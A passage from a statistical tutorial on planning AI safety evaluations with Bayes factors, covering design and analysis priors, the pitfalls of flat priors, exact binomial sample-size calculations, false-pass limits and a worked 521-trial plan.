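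Planners who use significance tests make the same choices implicitly. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) show in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* that, for measurements that follow a bell curve, the classical sample-size formula agrees with a Bayesian calculation that minimises the loss from wrong decisions. The usual error limits of 5% and 10% therefore correspond to particular prior odds and losses.

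### Separate priors for planning and analysis

When a hypothesis covers a range of failure rates, the planner needs a prior for how likely each rate in the range is. Bayes-factor planning uses priors twice. The *design prior* describes the systems that might be evaluated, and the planner uses it before testing to predict how often each verdict will occur. The *analysis prior* is used to calculate the Bayes factor once the results are in.

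Kelter and Pawel credit this distinction to O'Hagan and Stevens (2001), in *Bayesian Assessment of Sample Size for Clinical Trials of Cost-Effectiveness*, as do Pawel and Held. The two priors are kept separate because they affect different people. A developer may have good private reasons to think that a new model fails about 0.3% of the time, and should use them when deciding how many trials to pay for. If the guess is wrong, the developer wastes money or gets an inconclusive result. If the same guess goes into the Bayes factor, it affects the evidence that everyone else sees. Wilson and colleagues note that regulators are unlikely to accept a sponsor's own beliefs in the analysis of a drug trial. The statistician Andrew Gelman adds in *Specifying a prior distribution for a clinical trial* (2008) that the standards for a power calculation are much looser than for a prior used in the analysis,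 because a power calculation only needs a reasonable assumption and becomes irrelevant once the data arrive.

Wilson and colleagues use a British trial of child psychotherapy as an example. The planners thought that between 62% and 92% of families would stay in contact until the end. Wilson and colleagues express this as a Beta(40, 10) design prior, which has a mean of 80%, and use the flat Beta(1, 1) as the analysis prior.

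Wong and Tendeiro report the objection that the distinction between the two priors is artificial when the analysis prior is informed, since both then describe the same beliefs about the same quantity. This is fair for a researcher working alone. In a safety evaluation, though, the developer often pays for the trials and someone else has to trust the result, so there are usually two sets of beliefs.

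The usual choice for both jobs is a *truncated beta* distribution, meaning a beta distribution cut off at the edges of the hypothesis and rescaled so that its total probability is 1. On a range from $l$ to $u$, its density is

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)\,\left[I_u(a,b) - I_l(a,b)\right]}$$

Here $B(a,b)$ is the beta function, a normalising constant, and $I_x(a,b)$ is the probability that an ordinary Beta($a$, $b$) variable is below $x$. With a cut-off of 1%, "acceptable" uses the range from 0 to 0.01 and "unacceptable" the range from 0.01 to 1. If there is a gap between the rates, the two ranges do not meet.

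To centre a prior on a chosen rate $p^*$, Kelter and Pawel set its peak there, which requires

$$a = \frac{p^*(b-2)+1}{1-p^*}$$

The sum $a+b$ measures the strength of the prior in imaginary earlier trials. In their drug example, Beta(5, 7) peaks at 40% and is worth 12 patients. Beta(3, 99) peaks at a 2% failure rate and is worth 102 trials. (Some statisticians count $a+b-2$ instead, so that the flat prior is worth nothing. The difference is small for strong priors.)

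For rare failures, a prior can peak at the right rate but have a much higher mean. If a planner sets the peak at 2% and chooses $b = 7$, as in the drug example, the formula gives $a = 1.12$. The mean of that distribution is about 14%, because it has a long tail of high failure rates. The mean of Beta(5, 7), by contrast, is 42%, which is close to its peak. A safety planner should therefore check the mean as well as the peak, and choose a larger $b$ if they are far apart.

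A flat design prior causes a similar problem. Above a 1% cut-off, it puts 91% of its weight on failure rates over 10%. Almost any number of trials would detect such systems, so the calculated power would be high even with too few trials to reliably detect a system that fails 2% of the time. Strengthening the prior doesn't always reduce the number of trials. In the drug example, the flat design prior requires 110 patients, a weak prior peaking at 40% requires 196, and one worth 62 patients requires 73. Kelter and Pawel explain that a prior centred on 40% removes both the hardest cases, just above 20%, and the easiest, near 100%. A weak prior mainly removes the easy cases, which raises the number of patients needed.

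The two priors can also conflict. Suppose the analysis compares failure rates of exactly 0.5% and exactly 2%, but the design prior for "unacceptable" includes some systems that fail less often than the break-even rate of one in 92 trials. More trials make those systems more likely to pass, so power can't reach 100% however large the evaluation is. Pawel and Held give an example, with a measured effect instead of a failure rate, in which power never exceeds 77.3%.

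### Nine clean trials

Suppose now that the planner uses a 1% cut-off and the flat Beta(1, 1) as the analysis prior, on the grounds that it treats every failure rate equally. Kelter and Pawel give the Bayes factor for $k$ failures in $n$ trials:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{I_{0.01}(a+k,\; b+n-k)}{1 - I_{0.01}(a+k,\; b+n-k)} \times \frac{1 - I_{0.01}(a,b)}{I_{0.01}(a,b)}$$

The first fraction is the odds after testing that the failure rate is at most 1%. The second divides by the odds before testing. When $a = 1$, the probability of a rate below 1% is simply $1 - 0.99^b$, and a clean run of $n$ trials adds $n$ to $b$. The formula becomes

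$$\text{BF} = \frac{0.99^{-(b+n)} - 1}{0.99^{-b} - 1}$$

For the flat prior, $b$ is 1 and the denominator is 1/99. After nine trials without a failure, the numerator is $0.99^{-10} - 1 = 0.106$, and the Bayes factor is 10.5. After eight, the Bayes factor is 9.4. Nine such trials are therefore enough for "strong evidence" that the system fails at most 1% of the time.

Nine trials without a failure is far too weak a safety standard. A system that fails 2% of trials has an 83% chance of meeting it, and one that fails 10% has a 39% chance.

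The arithmetic is right, but the problem is what "unacceptable" means under the flat prior. The prior treats all failure rates between 1% and 100% as equally likely, so the average unacceptable system fails 50.5% of the time. An unacceptable system drawn from this prior has only a 9.1% chance of producing nine clean trials, compared with 95.6% for an acceptable system, which gives a Bayes factor of 10.5. The nine trials are good evidence against a system that fails half the time, but few people were worried about a system that bad. The same trials give a Bayes factor of only 1.1 in favour of a failure rate of exactly 1% over one of exactly 2%.

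If we replace the flat prior with Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, the average unacceptable system fails 2% of the time, and fewer than one in 10,000 unacceptable systems fail more than 10% of the time. The denominator is $0.99^{-99} - 1 = 1.705$, so the numerator must reach 17.05 to give a Bayes factor of 10. This requires $99 + n$ to be at least 287.8, or 189 clean trials. A system that fails 2% of the time has only a 2.2% chance of passing all 189. With this prior, the original nine trials give a Bayes factor of 1.15.

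| Analysis prior | Average failure rate if "unacceptable" | Clean trials for a Bayes factor of 10 | Chance that a 2% system produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50.5% | 9 | 83% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 53% | 14 | 75% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10.9% | 58 | 31% |
| Beta(1, 69) | 2.4% | 170 | 3.2% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 2.0% | 189 | 2.2% |

Beta(½, ½), the *Jeffreys prior*, is another common default and hardly any better than the flat one. Sokolova and colleagues call it "misinformative" for comparing two treatments because it makes differences close to 100 percentage points the most likely, whereas most drugs change outcomes by a few points. Wilson and colleagues similarly warn that default priors can put too much weight on infeasible values, and that this matters most when the sample is small.

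The posterior probability would have revealed the problem. Under the flat prior, the probability that the failure rate is at most 1% starts at 1%, and nine clean trials raise it to only 9.6%. It stays low despite the large Bayes factor because the prior odds against such a low failure rate were 99 to 1. *A Bayesian Discrete Framework* gives a medical example of the same effect, in which someone from a population where HIV is rare tests positive but still has only a 4.75% probability of infection.

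Prior odds do not always provide protection, however, because an evaluator can use the flat prior inside the Bayes factor and then separately assume even odds between the hypotheses. Nine clean trials would then give a 91% probability that the system is acceptable, and a cost ratio of 10 would allow its release. To be consistent, the evaluator would use the prior odds of 1 to 99 that the flat prior implies. At the same cost ratio, the Bayes factor threshold would then be 990, and the system would need 238 clean trials.

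More data bring the posterior probabilities under the two priors closer together, but they do not remove the difference between the Bayes factors. After 300 clean trials, the posterior probability of "acceptable" is 95% with the flat prior and 98% with Beta(1, 99), while the Bayes factors are 1,940 and 32. In the cancer drug trial reanalysed in *Evaluation of a multi-arm multi-stage Bayesian design*, optimistic and sceptical priors worth one to five patients made little difference to the estimated response rates. A check of this kind on the estimates would not reveal a Bayes factor that was sixty times too large.

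### Finding a defensible prior

A planner who has nothing else to go on can choose a prior by asking a question about failure rates that an expert could answer. Sokolova and colleagues describe an analysis of the Challenger space shuttle disaster that did this. The statisticians had to set a prior for how temperature affects the rubber seals on the rocket boosters, and instead of guessing at abstract coefficients they stated beliefs about the chance of a seal failing at 55°F and at 75°F. For a safety evaluation, an expert might judge that the failure rate has probability $q$ of being below $x$. The matching Beta(1, $b$) prior has

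$$b = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-x)}$$

Setting $b$ to 69 makes a rate below 1% as likely as a rate above it. Beta(1, 69) is a sensible default for a 1% cut-off because these even prior odds make the Bayes factor equal to the posterior odds. An evaluator who uses it can't get the result seen with the nine trials, where a large Bayes factor accompanied a small posterior probability.

Results from an earlier model are a more informative source. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a prior as a summary of information available before the study. One example in the guidance is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022. Its main trial formally incorporated data from an earlier, smaller trial.

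*A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design* starts from a flat prior and adds the 10 successes and 28 failures from a historical study, which gives Beta(11, 29). If a previous AI model failed 8 times in 1,000 trials, the same method gives Beta(9, 993) for its failure rate.

It is harder to judge whether the old results are relevant. FDA reviewers accepted adult data in two diabetes drug applications for children because the disease works similarly in both groups. Two versions of an AI model may have less in common. The developer may have trained the new one on the prompts that the old one failed, or given it tools that the old one lacked. The planner can therefore discount the old results. For instance, counting each old trial as a tenth of a trial turns 8 failures in 1,000 trials into a Beta(1.8, 100.2) prior.

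Another common precaution is to mix the historical prior half and half with a flat one, so that new data can outweigh the old. For rare failures, this brings back the problem of the nine trials. If half the prior is Beta(9, 993) and half is flat, about three-quarters of the weight on "unacceptable" comes from the flat half. Nine clean trials remove most of the flat half's contribution and give a Bayes factor of 3.2, already past the lower conventional threshold. Mixing in Beta(1, 69) instead of the flat prior avoids this.

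Pilot runs on the new system are more relevant than results from an old one. A pilot of 100 trials with one failure updates a Beta(1, 99) prior to Beta(2, 198). Including the pilot trials in the final count would then use the same evidence twice. Small pilots provide little information about rare failures, so they are more useful for the design prior than for the analysis prior.

### Choosing a prior to get a pass

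A developer who wants a pass can choose a prior that makes one likely. If the evaluation reports a posterior probability, the developer can choose a prior concentrated on low failure rates. Beta(1, 999), for example, gives a probability above 99.99% that the rate is below 1% before any testing. If the evaluation reports a Bayes factor, the same prior makes it hard to pass, because its weight above 1% is mostly on rates just above 1%, which are hard to rule out. Even with no failures, the system would need 230 trials to pass. To make passing easier, the developer would instead choose a prior that puts much of its weight on very high failure rates, as the flat prior does. Readers may not notice the effect of this choice, because a flat prior looks neutral.

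Using two exact rates removes the priors within each hypothesis, but a developer can still use the same trick when choosing the rates. Calling 10% unacceptable instead of 2% shortens the clean run needed for a Bayes factor of 10 from 152 trials to 23, though readers can at least see the 10% and object to it.

Fixing the choices in advance is part of the answer. Kaur recommends publicly registering the target failure rates, the sampling method and the decision criteria before any decision to deploy, and reporting the evidence threshold together with the cost ratio and prior odds used to set it. The analysis prior should be registered too. Registration prevents a developer from trying several priors on the results and reporting the best one, but it doesn't prevent them from registering a favourable prior in the first place.

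Evaluators can report the Bayes factor under several priors. Spiegelhalter, in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*, proposes a "community" of priors that represents the different people with a stake in the result, including a sceptic. The FDA's draft likewise has sections on sceptical priors and sensitivity analysis. In a safety evaluation, the sceptic's prior for the "unacceptable" hypothesis should be concentrated near the lowest rate that would cause concern. The choice of prior can change the verdict. With a threshold of 10, nine clean trials pass under the flat prior, but under Beta(1, 99) they give a Bayes factor below 1.2. The plan should state beforehand which prior determines the verdict if the results differ, and the sceptic's is the safest choice.

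A further safeguard is to calculate how often an unacceptable system would pass. This calculation uses the analysis prior only to find the passing score. According to *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA's draft still requires control of the false-positive rate when the prior is noninformative. The nine-trial rule uses a noninformative prior and would not meet this requirement, because a system that fails 2% of the time would have an 83% chance of passing.

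## Calculating the number of trials

If the hypotheses are two exact failure rates, a planner can find the number of trials with a formula and a binomial calculator. If they cover ranges of rates, a short program can try different numbers of trials until it finds one that is good enough. In the running example, with failure rates of 0.5% and 2% and an evidence threshold of 10, the planner needs at least 453 trials for an 80% chance of the correct verdict whichever rate is true. A plan of 521 trials is safer, because adding a few trials to 453 can lower that chance.

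### Two exact rates

Kaur's formula for a clean run gives 152 trials in the running example. A system that fails 0.5% of the time gets through 152 trials without a failure only 47% of the time, so a usable plan has to allow some failures. Let $C$ be the evidence threshold, $p_s$ the acceptable rate and $p_u$ the unacceptable one. The smallest number of trials in which $k$ failures still earn a pass is

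$$n_k = \frac{\ln C + k \,\ln\dfrac{p_u(1-p_s)}{p_s(1-p_u)}}{\ln\dfrac{1-p_s}{1-p_u}}$$

rounded up. With $k = 0$ this is Kaur's formula. Each failure adds the same number of trials, about 92 in the running example, so a system can pass with no failures in 152 trials, one in 244, two in 337 or three in 429. Replacing $\ln C$ with $-\ln C$, and rounding down, gives the largest number of trials in which $k$ failures still count as a fail. Seven failures, for instance, are a fail in any evaluation of up to 494 trials.

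The planner can use the formula to find which failure counts earn a pass, but needs the binomial distribution to calculate how often a good system will produce them. With 429 trials, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has three or fewer failures 83% of the time.

### Formulas based on the bell curve

Pawel and Held give formulas that include the power directly. They assume that the estimate follows a bell curve around the true value, with a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. When the analysis compares two exact values that differ by $\Delta$, and one of them is the truth, the number of observations is

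$$n = \frac{\sigma^2\left(z + \sqrt{z^2 + 2\ln C}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $z$ is 0.84 for 80% power.

Their medical example is a trial of the antidepressant mirtazapine for agitation in people with dementia. The usual significance-test formula gave 99 patients per group to detect a six-point drop on an agitation scale. For an 80% chance of a Bayes factor of 10, the trial would have needed 124 per group. If the planners had been unsure of the effect's size and had described it with a bell curve centred on six points with a standard deviation of two, it would have needed 195.

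A formula gives the number of trials, $n$, whenever the analysis compares two exact values and the target power is below the maximum that the design prior allows. The design prior can be an exact value or a bell curve. If the analysis prior is a bell curve, Pawel and Held found a formula only for the case where the design and analysis priors have the same variance and both centre on the null value. They consider that case unrealistic, since researchers usually plan a study because they expect an effect. In other cases, $n$ appears both inside and outside a logarithm, so the planner has to solve the equation numerically.

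These formulas work badly for rare failures because they use a single variance, while the variance of a pass-fail trial, $p(1-p)$, is about four times as large at a 2% failure rate as at 0.5%. For the running example, the calculation gives 219 trials with the variance at 0.5% and 863 with the variance at 2%. A plan with 219 trials would be poor, because a system with a 0.5% failure rate would have only a 33% chance of passing, not the intended 80%.

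The normal approximation also gets the shape of the distribution wrong. A system with a 0.5% failure rate averages about 1.1 failures in 219 trials, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 15% of its probability on counts below zero. Pawel and Held warn that the approximation can be inadequate when the sample is small or the variance is badly wrong. When failures are rare, a sample of several hundred trials is still small in this sense because it contains only a few failures.

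Replacing each rate $p$ with $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose variance hardly depends on the rate, partly fixes the problem. Pawel and Held list this scale for comparisons of two groups, and the version for one group gives 490 trials in the running example. That is much closer, although a system with a true rate of 0.5% still passes only 77% of the time. The formula is good enough for a first guess at the budget, but there is little reason to approximate in the plan itself because the exact calculation is easy.

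### The exact method, step by step

Kelter and Pawel describe an exact method for pass-fail counts that also works when the hypotheses cover ranges of rates. It has eight steps.

1. Choose a design prior for each hypothesis.
2. Choose an analysis prior for each hypothesis.
3. Calculate the probability of every possible failure count under each prior.
4. Divide the probability of each count under "acceptable" by its probability under "unacceptable", using the analysis priors. This gives the Bayes factor.
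5. Solve for the failure count at which the Bayes factor equals the threshold.
6. Round the solution to a whole number of failures, which is the critical count.
7. Add up the probabilities of the counts that lead to each verdict, using the design priors.
8. Repeat with more trials until these totals meet the planner's targets, and keep the smallest number that does.

The third step needs the *predictive distribution*, which is the binomial distribution averaged over a prior. For a beta prior cut off at $l$ and $u$, the average is

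$$m(k) = \int_l^u \binom{n}{k} p^k(1-p)^{n-k} \; \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)\,[I_u(a,b)-I_l(a,b)]}\; dp$$

The powers of $p$ combine into $p^{a+k-1}$ and those of $1-p$ into $(1-p)^{b+n-k-1}$. What remains under the integral is an unnormalised beta distribution with parameters $a+k$ and $b+n-k$, so the integral from $l$ to $u$ equals $B(a+k,\,b+n-k)$ times the probability that this distribution puts between $l$ and $u$. The result is

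$$m(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, \frac{B(a+k,\; b+n-k)}{B(a,b)} \cdot \frac{I_u(a+k,\, b+n-k) - I_l(a+k,\, b+n-k)}{I_u(a,b) - I_l(a,b)}$$

The February 2025 draft of the paper has a misprint in this formula. It gives $B(a+b,\, b+n-y)$, where $y$ is the count, but the derivation gives $B(a+y,\, b+n-y)$. For a single trial with a flat prior from 0 to 1, the two possible counts should each have probability 1/2, but the printed version gives 1/6 and 1/2, which don't add up to 1. The misprint doesn't seem to affect the paper's results, since the corrected formula reproduces the power reported for the main example.

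The fifth step uses *root-finding*, which means solving an equation numerically. It works because the Bayes factor falls steadily as failures increase, so it equals any given threshold at most once. In the running example with 429 trials, the Bayes factor is 10 at 3.007 failures and 1/10 at 6.29 failures. The system therefore passes with three failures or fewer and fails with seven or more. If the evaluation is too small, no failure count reaches the threshold. With fewer than 152 trials, for example, the system can't pass even with zero failures.

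### The cancer trial

Kelter and Pawel apply the method to the lung cancer trial mentioned earlier, in which the standard treatment helps about 20% of patients. They test the hypothesis that the drug's response rate is at most 20% against the hypothesis that it is more than 20%. A patient who responds to the drug corresponds to a failure in a safety evaluation, so a drug that works corresponds to an unacceptable system.

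With flat priors and a Bayes factor threshold of 10, the smallest trial with 90% power has 110 patients. In a trial of that size, 31 or more responses are strong evidence that the drug beats the standard treatment. The probability of getting that many responses is 90.05% if the drug's response rate is drawn from the flat prior above 20%, and 0.16% if it is drawn from the flat prior below 20%.

A trial needs 245 patients to have a 90% chance of producing strong evidence that a *useless* drug is useless. It needs this many because the range below 20% is much narrower than the range above it. A plan with 90% power can miss roughly the hardest tenth of the cases in each range, which are those closest to the cut-off. Above 20%, that tenth runs from 20% to 28%, so the trial mainly has to detect drugs that help at least 28% of patients. Below 20%, it runs only from 18% to 20%, so the trial has to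 identify drugs much closer to the cut-off. In a safety evaluation, the acceptable range is a narrow one just above zero, and a pass can likewise take many more trials than a fail. A planner who uses the paper's "power" to choose the number of trials will have enough to catch bad systems, but may find that good ones rarely pass.

The number of patients also depends on the design prior for a drug that works. The table shows the number of patients needed for 90% power as that prior concentrates around a response rate of 40%.

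| Design prior above 20% | Patients, threshold 10 | Patients, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 110 | 61 |
| Worth 5.3 patients | 196 | 108 |
| Worth 12 patients | 170 | 99 |
| Worth 32 patients | 98 | 61 |
| Worth 62 patients | 73 | 48 |
| Exactly 40% | 53 | 36 |

The number of patients needed first rises as the prior gets stronger, because a weak prior mainly takes weight away from the easy cases. The flat prior has 12.5% of its weight between 20% and 30%, where a working drug is hardest to recognise, and the prior worth 5.3 patients has about 17% there. The prior worth 62 patients has less than 5% of its weight in that range, so the trial can be much smaller.

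Kelter and Pawel point out that the last row is very optimistic. To reach 53 patients with a beta prior, they had to use one as informative as data from 16,667 patients, and anyone with that much data would not need the trial. Their argument also applies to safety evaluations planned around two exact failure rates. Such a plan has enough trials if the planner treats 2% as the lowest failure rate worth detecting, since higher rates are easier to detect, but too few if the planner also wants to detect systems that fail 1.5% of the time.

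### Four probabilities, and why they zigzag

For each number of trials, a safety planner needs to know the probability of four outcomes: a false pass, a false alarm, a *correct pass* (an acceptable system passes), and a *correct fail* (an unacceptable system fails).

The remaining probability is the chance of an inconclusive result. Kelter and Pawel build their method around three "core metrics", which correspond to the correct fail, the false alarm and the correct pass. They leave out the false pass. In their example, that error would be strong evidence against a drug that works, which might lead a company to abandon it. In a safety evaluation, a false pass means releasing a dangerous system, so the planner has to add it as a fourth metric.

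The table gives all four for the running example.

| Trials | Pass with | Fail with | Correct pass | Correct fail | False pass | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 394 | 0–2 failures | 6 or more | 68% | 80% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 429 | 0–3 failures | 7 or more | 83% | 75% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 453 | 0–3 failures | 7 or more | 81% | 80% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 520 | 0–3 failures | 8 or more | 74% | 82% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
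| 521 | 0–4 failures | 8 or more | 88% | 82% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The chance of a correct pass zigzags, just as the power of the exact binomial test does. It falls from 83% at 429 trials to 74% at 520, then jumps to 88% at 521, when the limit rises to four failures. The chance of a correct fail also zigzags, but its jumps come at different numbers of trials.

This makes it risky to plan for each verdict separately. Kelter and Pawel suggest finding the smallest number of trials for each requirement and taking the larger one. In the running example, 394 is the smallest number that gives an 80% chance of a correct fail, and 429 is the smallest for a correct pass. But with 429 trials, the chance of a correct fail drops to 75%. The planner should therefore check every requirement at the final number of trials. In this example, the smallest number that meets both requirements is 453.

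The zigzag affects every method for binomial counts, and the software includes a check for it. The search accepts a number of trials only if the power stays on target for at least ten further observations. Ten is enough to catch many of the reversals in a drug trial with a response rate of 20% or 40%, but too few for rare failures, where each limit on the number of failures applies for about 92 trials. A search for an 80% chance of a correct pass would accept 429 trials because the chance stays above 80% up to 459, but the chance is below 80% from 460 to 520.

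The drop matters whenever the number of completed trials differs from the plan. If ten of 429 trials crash, the limit falls back to two failures, and the chance of a correct pass falls to 65%. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the probabilities over at least one full step, here 92 trials, and choosing a number with a margin above and below it. In the running example, every plan with 521 or more trials has at least an 80% chance of each correct verdict, so scheduling about 540 would leave room for crashes.

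### A limit on false passes

A Bayes factor threshold automatically limits false passes. Let $m_A(k)$ and $m_U(k)$ be the predictive probabilities of $k$ failures under the analysis priors for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and let $S$ be the set of counts that earn a pass. Every count in $S$ has a Bayes factor of at least $C$, which means that $m_U(k) \le m_A(k)/C$. Adding these up gives

$$P(\text{false pass}) = \sum_{k \in S} m_U(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k \in S} m_A(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{C}$$

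The last step holds because the probabilities of the counts in $S$ can't add up to more than 1. With a threshold of 10, the probability of a false pass is therefore at most 10%, however many trials there are. The middle expression is the probability of a correct pass divided by $C$, so the limit is tighter when good systems seldom pass. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped shows that the probability of a false alarm is also at most $1/C$.

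The false-pass probability in this proof is an average over the analysis prior for "unacceptable". If that prior is a single rate, such as 2%, the limit applies to systems with exactly that rate. If it covers a range, some systems in the range can pass far more often than the limit suggests, as long as others pass less often. The limit also does not apply to an average over a different design prior. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) draws the same distinction for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. When the null hypothesis is one exact value, a Bayes factor threshold limits the false-positive rate at that value, even if the experimenter checks after every observation. The limit on missed effects is only an average over the prior for effect size.

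The nine-trial rule from the discussion of flat priors limits how often unacceptable systems pass on average, but some pass far more often. With a 1% cut-off and a flat prior, unacceptable systems complete nine trials without a failure 9.1% of the time on average, which is within the 10% limit. A system with a 2% failure rate passes 83% of the time. More trials would not solve this problem near the cut-off. Even with 10,000 trials, a system with a failure rate barely above 1% would pass about nine times in ten, because under this prior a Bayes factor of 10 corresponds to posterior odds of only 10 to 99 that the system is acceptable.

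Kelter and Pawel give a milder example, based on Emily Rosa's experiment testing whether practitioners of "therapeutic touch" could sense which of their hands was near hers. With 50 tries, flat priors and a threshold of 10, the chance of finding strong evidence for the ability averages 0.67% over success rates from 0 to 50%. The chance is 10.13% if practitioners are simply guessing, with a success rate of exactly 50%. The design therefore meets a 5% limit on average but exceeds it at the success rate most sceptics would expect.

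A planner can find the worst case without searching, because a system's chance of passing falls as its failure rate rises. The worst unacceptable rate for false passes is therefore the lowest one, and the worst acceptable rate for false alarms is the highest one. If the plan passes systems with at most $c$ failures, the check on false passes is

$$P(X \le c \mid n,\; \text{lowest unacceptable rate}) \le \alpha$$

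where $\alpha$ is the largest false-pass probability that the planner will accept. A *calibrated design* is one that keeps its error probabilities within such limits.

Suppose a planner uses a 1% cut-off, the Beta(1, 99) analysis prior and a rule that passes a system after 189 clean trials. The average false-pass probability is 5.1%, but a system with a failure rate barely above 1% passes 15% of the time. Lowering that 15% to 5% takes 299 clean trials, equivalent to raising the evidence threshold from 10 to about 31. A planner who doesn't mind passing a system that fails 1.1% of the time could instead apply the 5% limit at a failure rate of 2%, where a system passes the original rule only 2.2% of the time. Either choice is defensible, but the plan should state the failure rate at which the limit applies.

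### When to simulate

Many planners find these probabilities by Monte Carlo simulation instead, drawing a failure rate from the design prior for each simulated evaluation and recording the verdict. The typical size of the random error in the result is the *Monte Carlo standard error*:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability being estimated and $N$ is the number of simulated evaluations. For a power of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 simulations and 0.4 points with 10,000.

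Kelter and Pawel criticise tutorials that recommend a fixed number of simulations, often 10,000, because the same number can be too few for one design and more than another needs. They want every simulated result reported with its standard error. Small error probabilities are hard to estimate from few simulations. The averaged false-alarm probability in their cancer trial is 0.16%, so 1,000 simulations would contain one or two false alarms on average, and about one time in five they would contain none.

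Simulation is also a poor way to find the exact number of trials a plan needs. In the running example, the chance of a correct pass is 80.1% with 459 trials and just under 80% with 460. The planner would need hundreds of thousands of simulated evaluations at each size to distinguish that real drop from random error.

None of this is necessary for independent trials, because an evaluation with 521 trials has only 522 possible counts, and a computer can add up their exact probabilities almost instantly.

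Simulation is still the right tool when the planner can't list the possible results or calculate their probabilities. This happens when an evaluation has several layers of variation, such as prompts within topics, or when an attacker's next prompt depends on the last reply. The simulation's standard error is usually small compared with the uncertainty about the assumptions. Planners can also use simulation to check their own code. If a plan should have 80% power but the simulation gives 70%, there is a mistake somewhere.

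### Comparing a model with a baseline

A developer may want to know whether a new model fails more often than the current one, rather than more often than a fixed acceptable rate. The current model's failure rate is also uncertain. Kelter (2026) extends the method to trials with two groups in *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, and the same calculation works for two models.

With two groups, the critical count for one model depends on the other model's result. The program therefore calculates the Bayes factor for every pair of counts and adds up the predictive probabilities of the pairs that reach the threshold. In Kelter's example, each group has five patients, so there are 36 possible pairs. With flat priors, 12 of them give a Bayes factor of at least 3 in favour of a difference. Each pair has a probability of 1/36 if the rates differ, so the power is 12/36, or about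 33%.

Kelter reports that the calculation takes seconds for groups of up to 100, while simulation takes hours. Safety comparisons need much larger groups. The classical formula gives 3,679 trials per model for distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, which produces 13.5 million possible pairs of failure counts. A program can skip most of these pairs because they involve hundreds of failures, which is very improbable when failure rates are low.

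The choice of hypotheses matters a great deal here. One option is to test whether the two rates are equal. If neither model fails in $n$ trials, flat priors give a Bayes factor in favour of equality of

$$\text{BF} = \frac{(n+1)^2}{2n+1}$$

If neither model fails, the Bayes factor for equal failure rates passes 10 at only 19 trials per model. Suppose one model fails 0.5% of the time and the other 2%. There is a 62% chance that neither fails in 19 trials, and the developer will then have "strong evidence" that they are equally safe. As with the nine-trial rule, this happens because two models with different failure rates usually differ greatly under flat priors, and runs without failures rule out only those large differences.

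A developer who wants to show that the new model is no worse should test "fails no more often than the baseline" against "fails more often". Kelter's method also covers this test. If both models have the same prior and complete the same number of trials without a failure, the Bayes factor is exactly 1. This is more sensible because the trials contain no information about which model is worse.

The gap between average and worst-case errors can be larger with two groups. Kelter reanalysed a trial of the drug riociguat in 119 patients with systemic sclerosis. With a threshold of 3, the false-positive probability was 1.7% on average but 9% at the worst rate the two groups could share. For a trial of a brain cancer vaccine, designs with thresholds of 3, 10 and 30 had worst-case false-positive probabilities of 32.7%, 12% and 4.1%, although the average probability already met the 5% limit at a threshold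 of 3. The planner has to try a grid of possible rates for the two models to find the worst case, since there is no longer one obvious rate to check.

The method assumes that the two groups are independent. If both models answer the same prompts, as is usual in AI evaluations, they will tend to fail on the same ones, and the calculation no longer applies. The planner then has to model the paired results, and probably run a simulation.

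### Software

Three packages for the programming language R cover most of these calculations.

| Package | What it covers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| bfpwr | Effects with a bell-curve estimate, and failure counts for one system | Formulas and root-finding |
| bfbin2arm | Failure counts for two independent systems | Exact sums over all pairs of counts |
| BFDA | Bayes factor designs more generally | Simulation |

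Pawel and Held wrote the R package bfpwr for their formulas, and Kelter and Pawel added the functions for binomial counts. Those functions report the three core metrics but not the probability of a false pass, which the planner has to calculate separately. For a fixed failure rate, this takes one line of R. For example, `pbinom(3, 429, 0.02)` returns the 2.7% chance that a system with a 2% failure rate fails at most three times in 429 trials and so passes.

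## A worked plan for one evaluation

Suppose a planner wants to tell systems that fail 0.5% of the time from systems that fail 2% of the time. Either verdict requires a Bayes factor of 10, trials are independent, and an acceptable system should have at least an 80% chance of passing. The plan needs 521 trials, or 337 if the planner assumes that acceptable systems usually fail well under 0.5% of the time. A standard 5% significance test needs 386. These numbers differ because the rules require different amounts of evidence and the planner can make different assumptions about acceptable systems.

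### From the threshold to a limit on failures

The first step is to turn the evidence threshold into a limit on failures. Taking logarithms of the Bayes factor for the two rates gives

$$\ln \text{BF} = 0.015190\,n - 1.401485\,k$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $k$ the number of failures. A pass requires $\ln \text{BF}$ to be at least $\ln 10 = 2.302585$, and a fail requires it to be at most $-2.302585$. Solving for $k$ gives both limits:

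$$\text{pass if } k \le \frac{0.015190\,n - 2.302585}{1.401485}, \qquad \text{fail if } k \ge \frac{0.015190\,n + 2.302585}{1.401485}$$

With 521 trials, the limits are 4.004 and 7.29. The system therefore passes with zero to four failures and fails with eight or more. Five, six or seven failures are inconclusive.

The second step is to calculate how often a good system stays within the limit. For 521 trials, the planner adds up the binomial probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four failures at a rate of 0.5%:

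$$7.3\% + 19.2\% + 25.1\% + 21.8\% + 14.2\% = 87.7\%$$

The third step is to repeat this for other numbers of trials. Each limit applies to a range of about 92 trials. The chance of a pass falls steadily within that range, so the planner only needs to calculate it at the two ends.

| Failures allowed | Number of trials | Chance that a 0.5% system passes, at the start of the range | At the end of the range |
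|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152–243 | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 244–336 | 65.5% | 49.9% |
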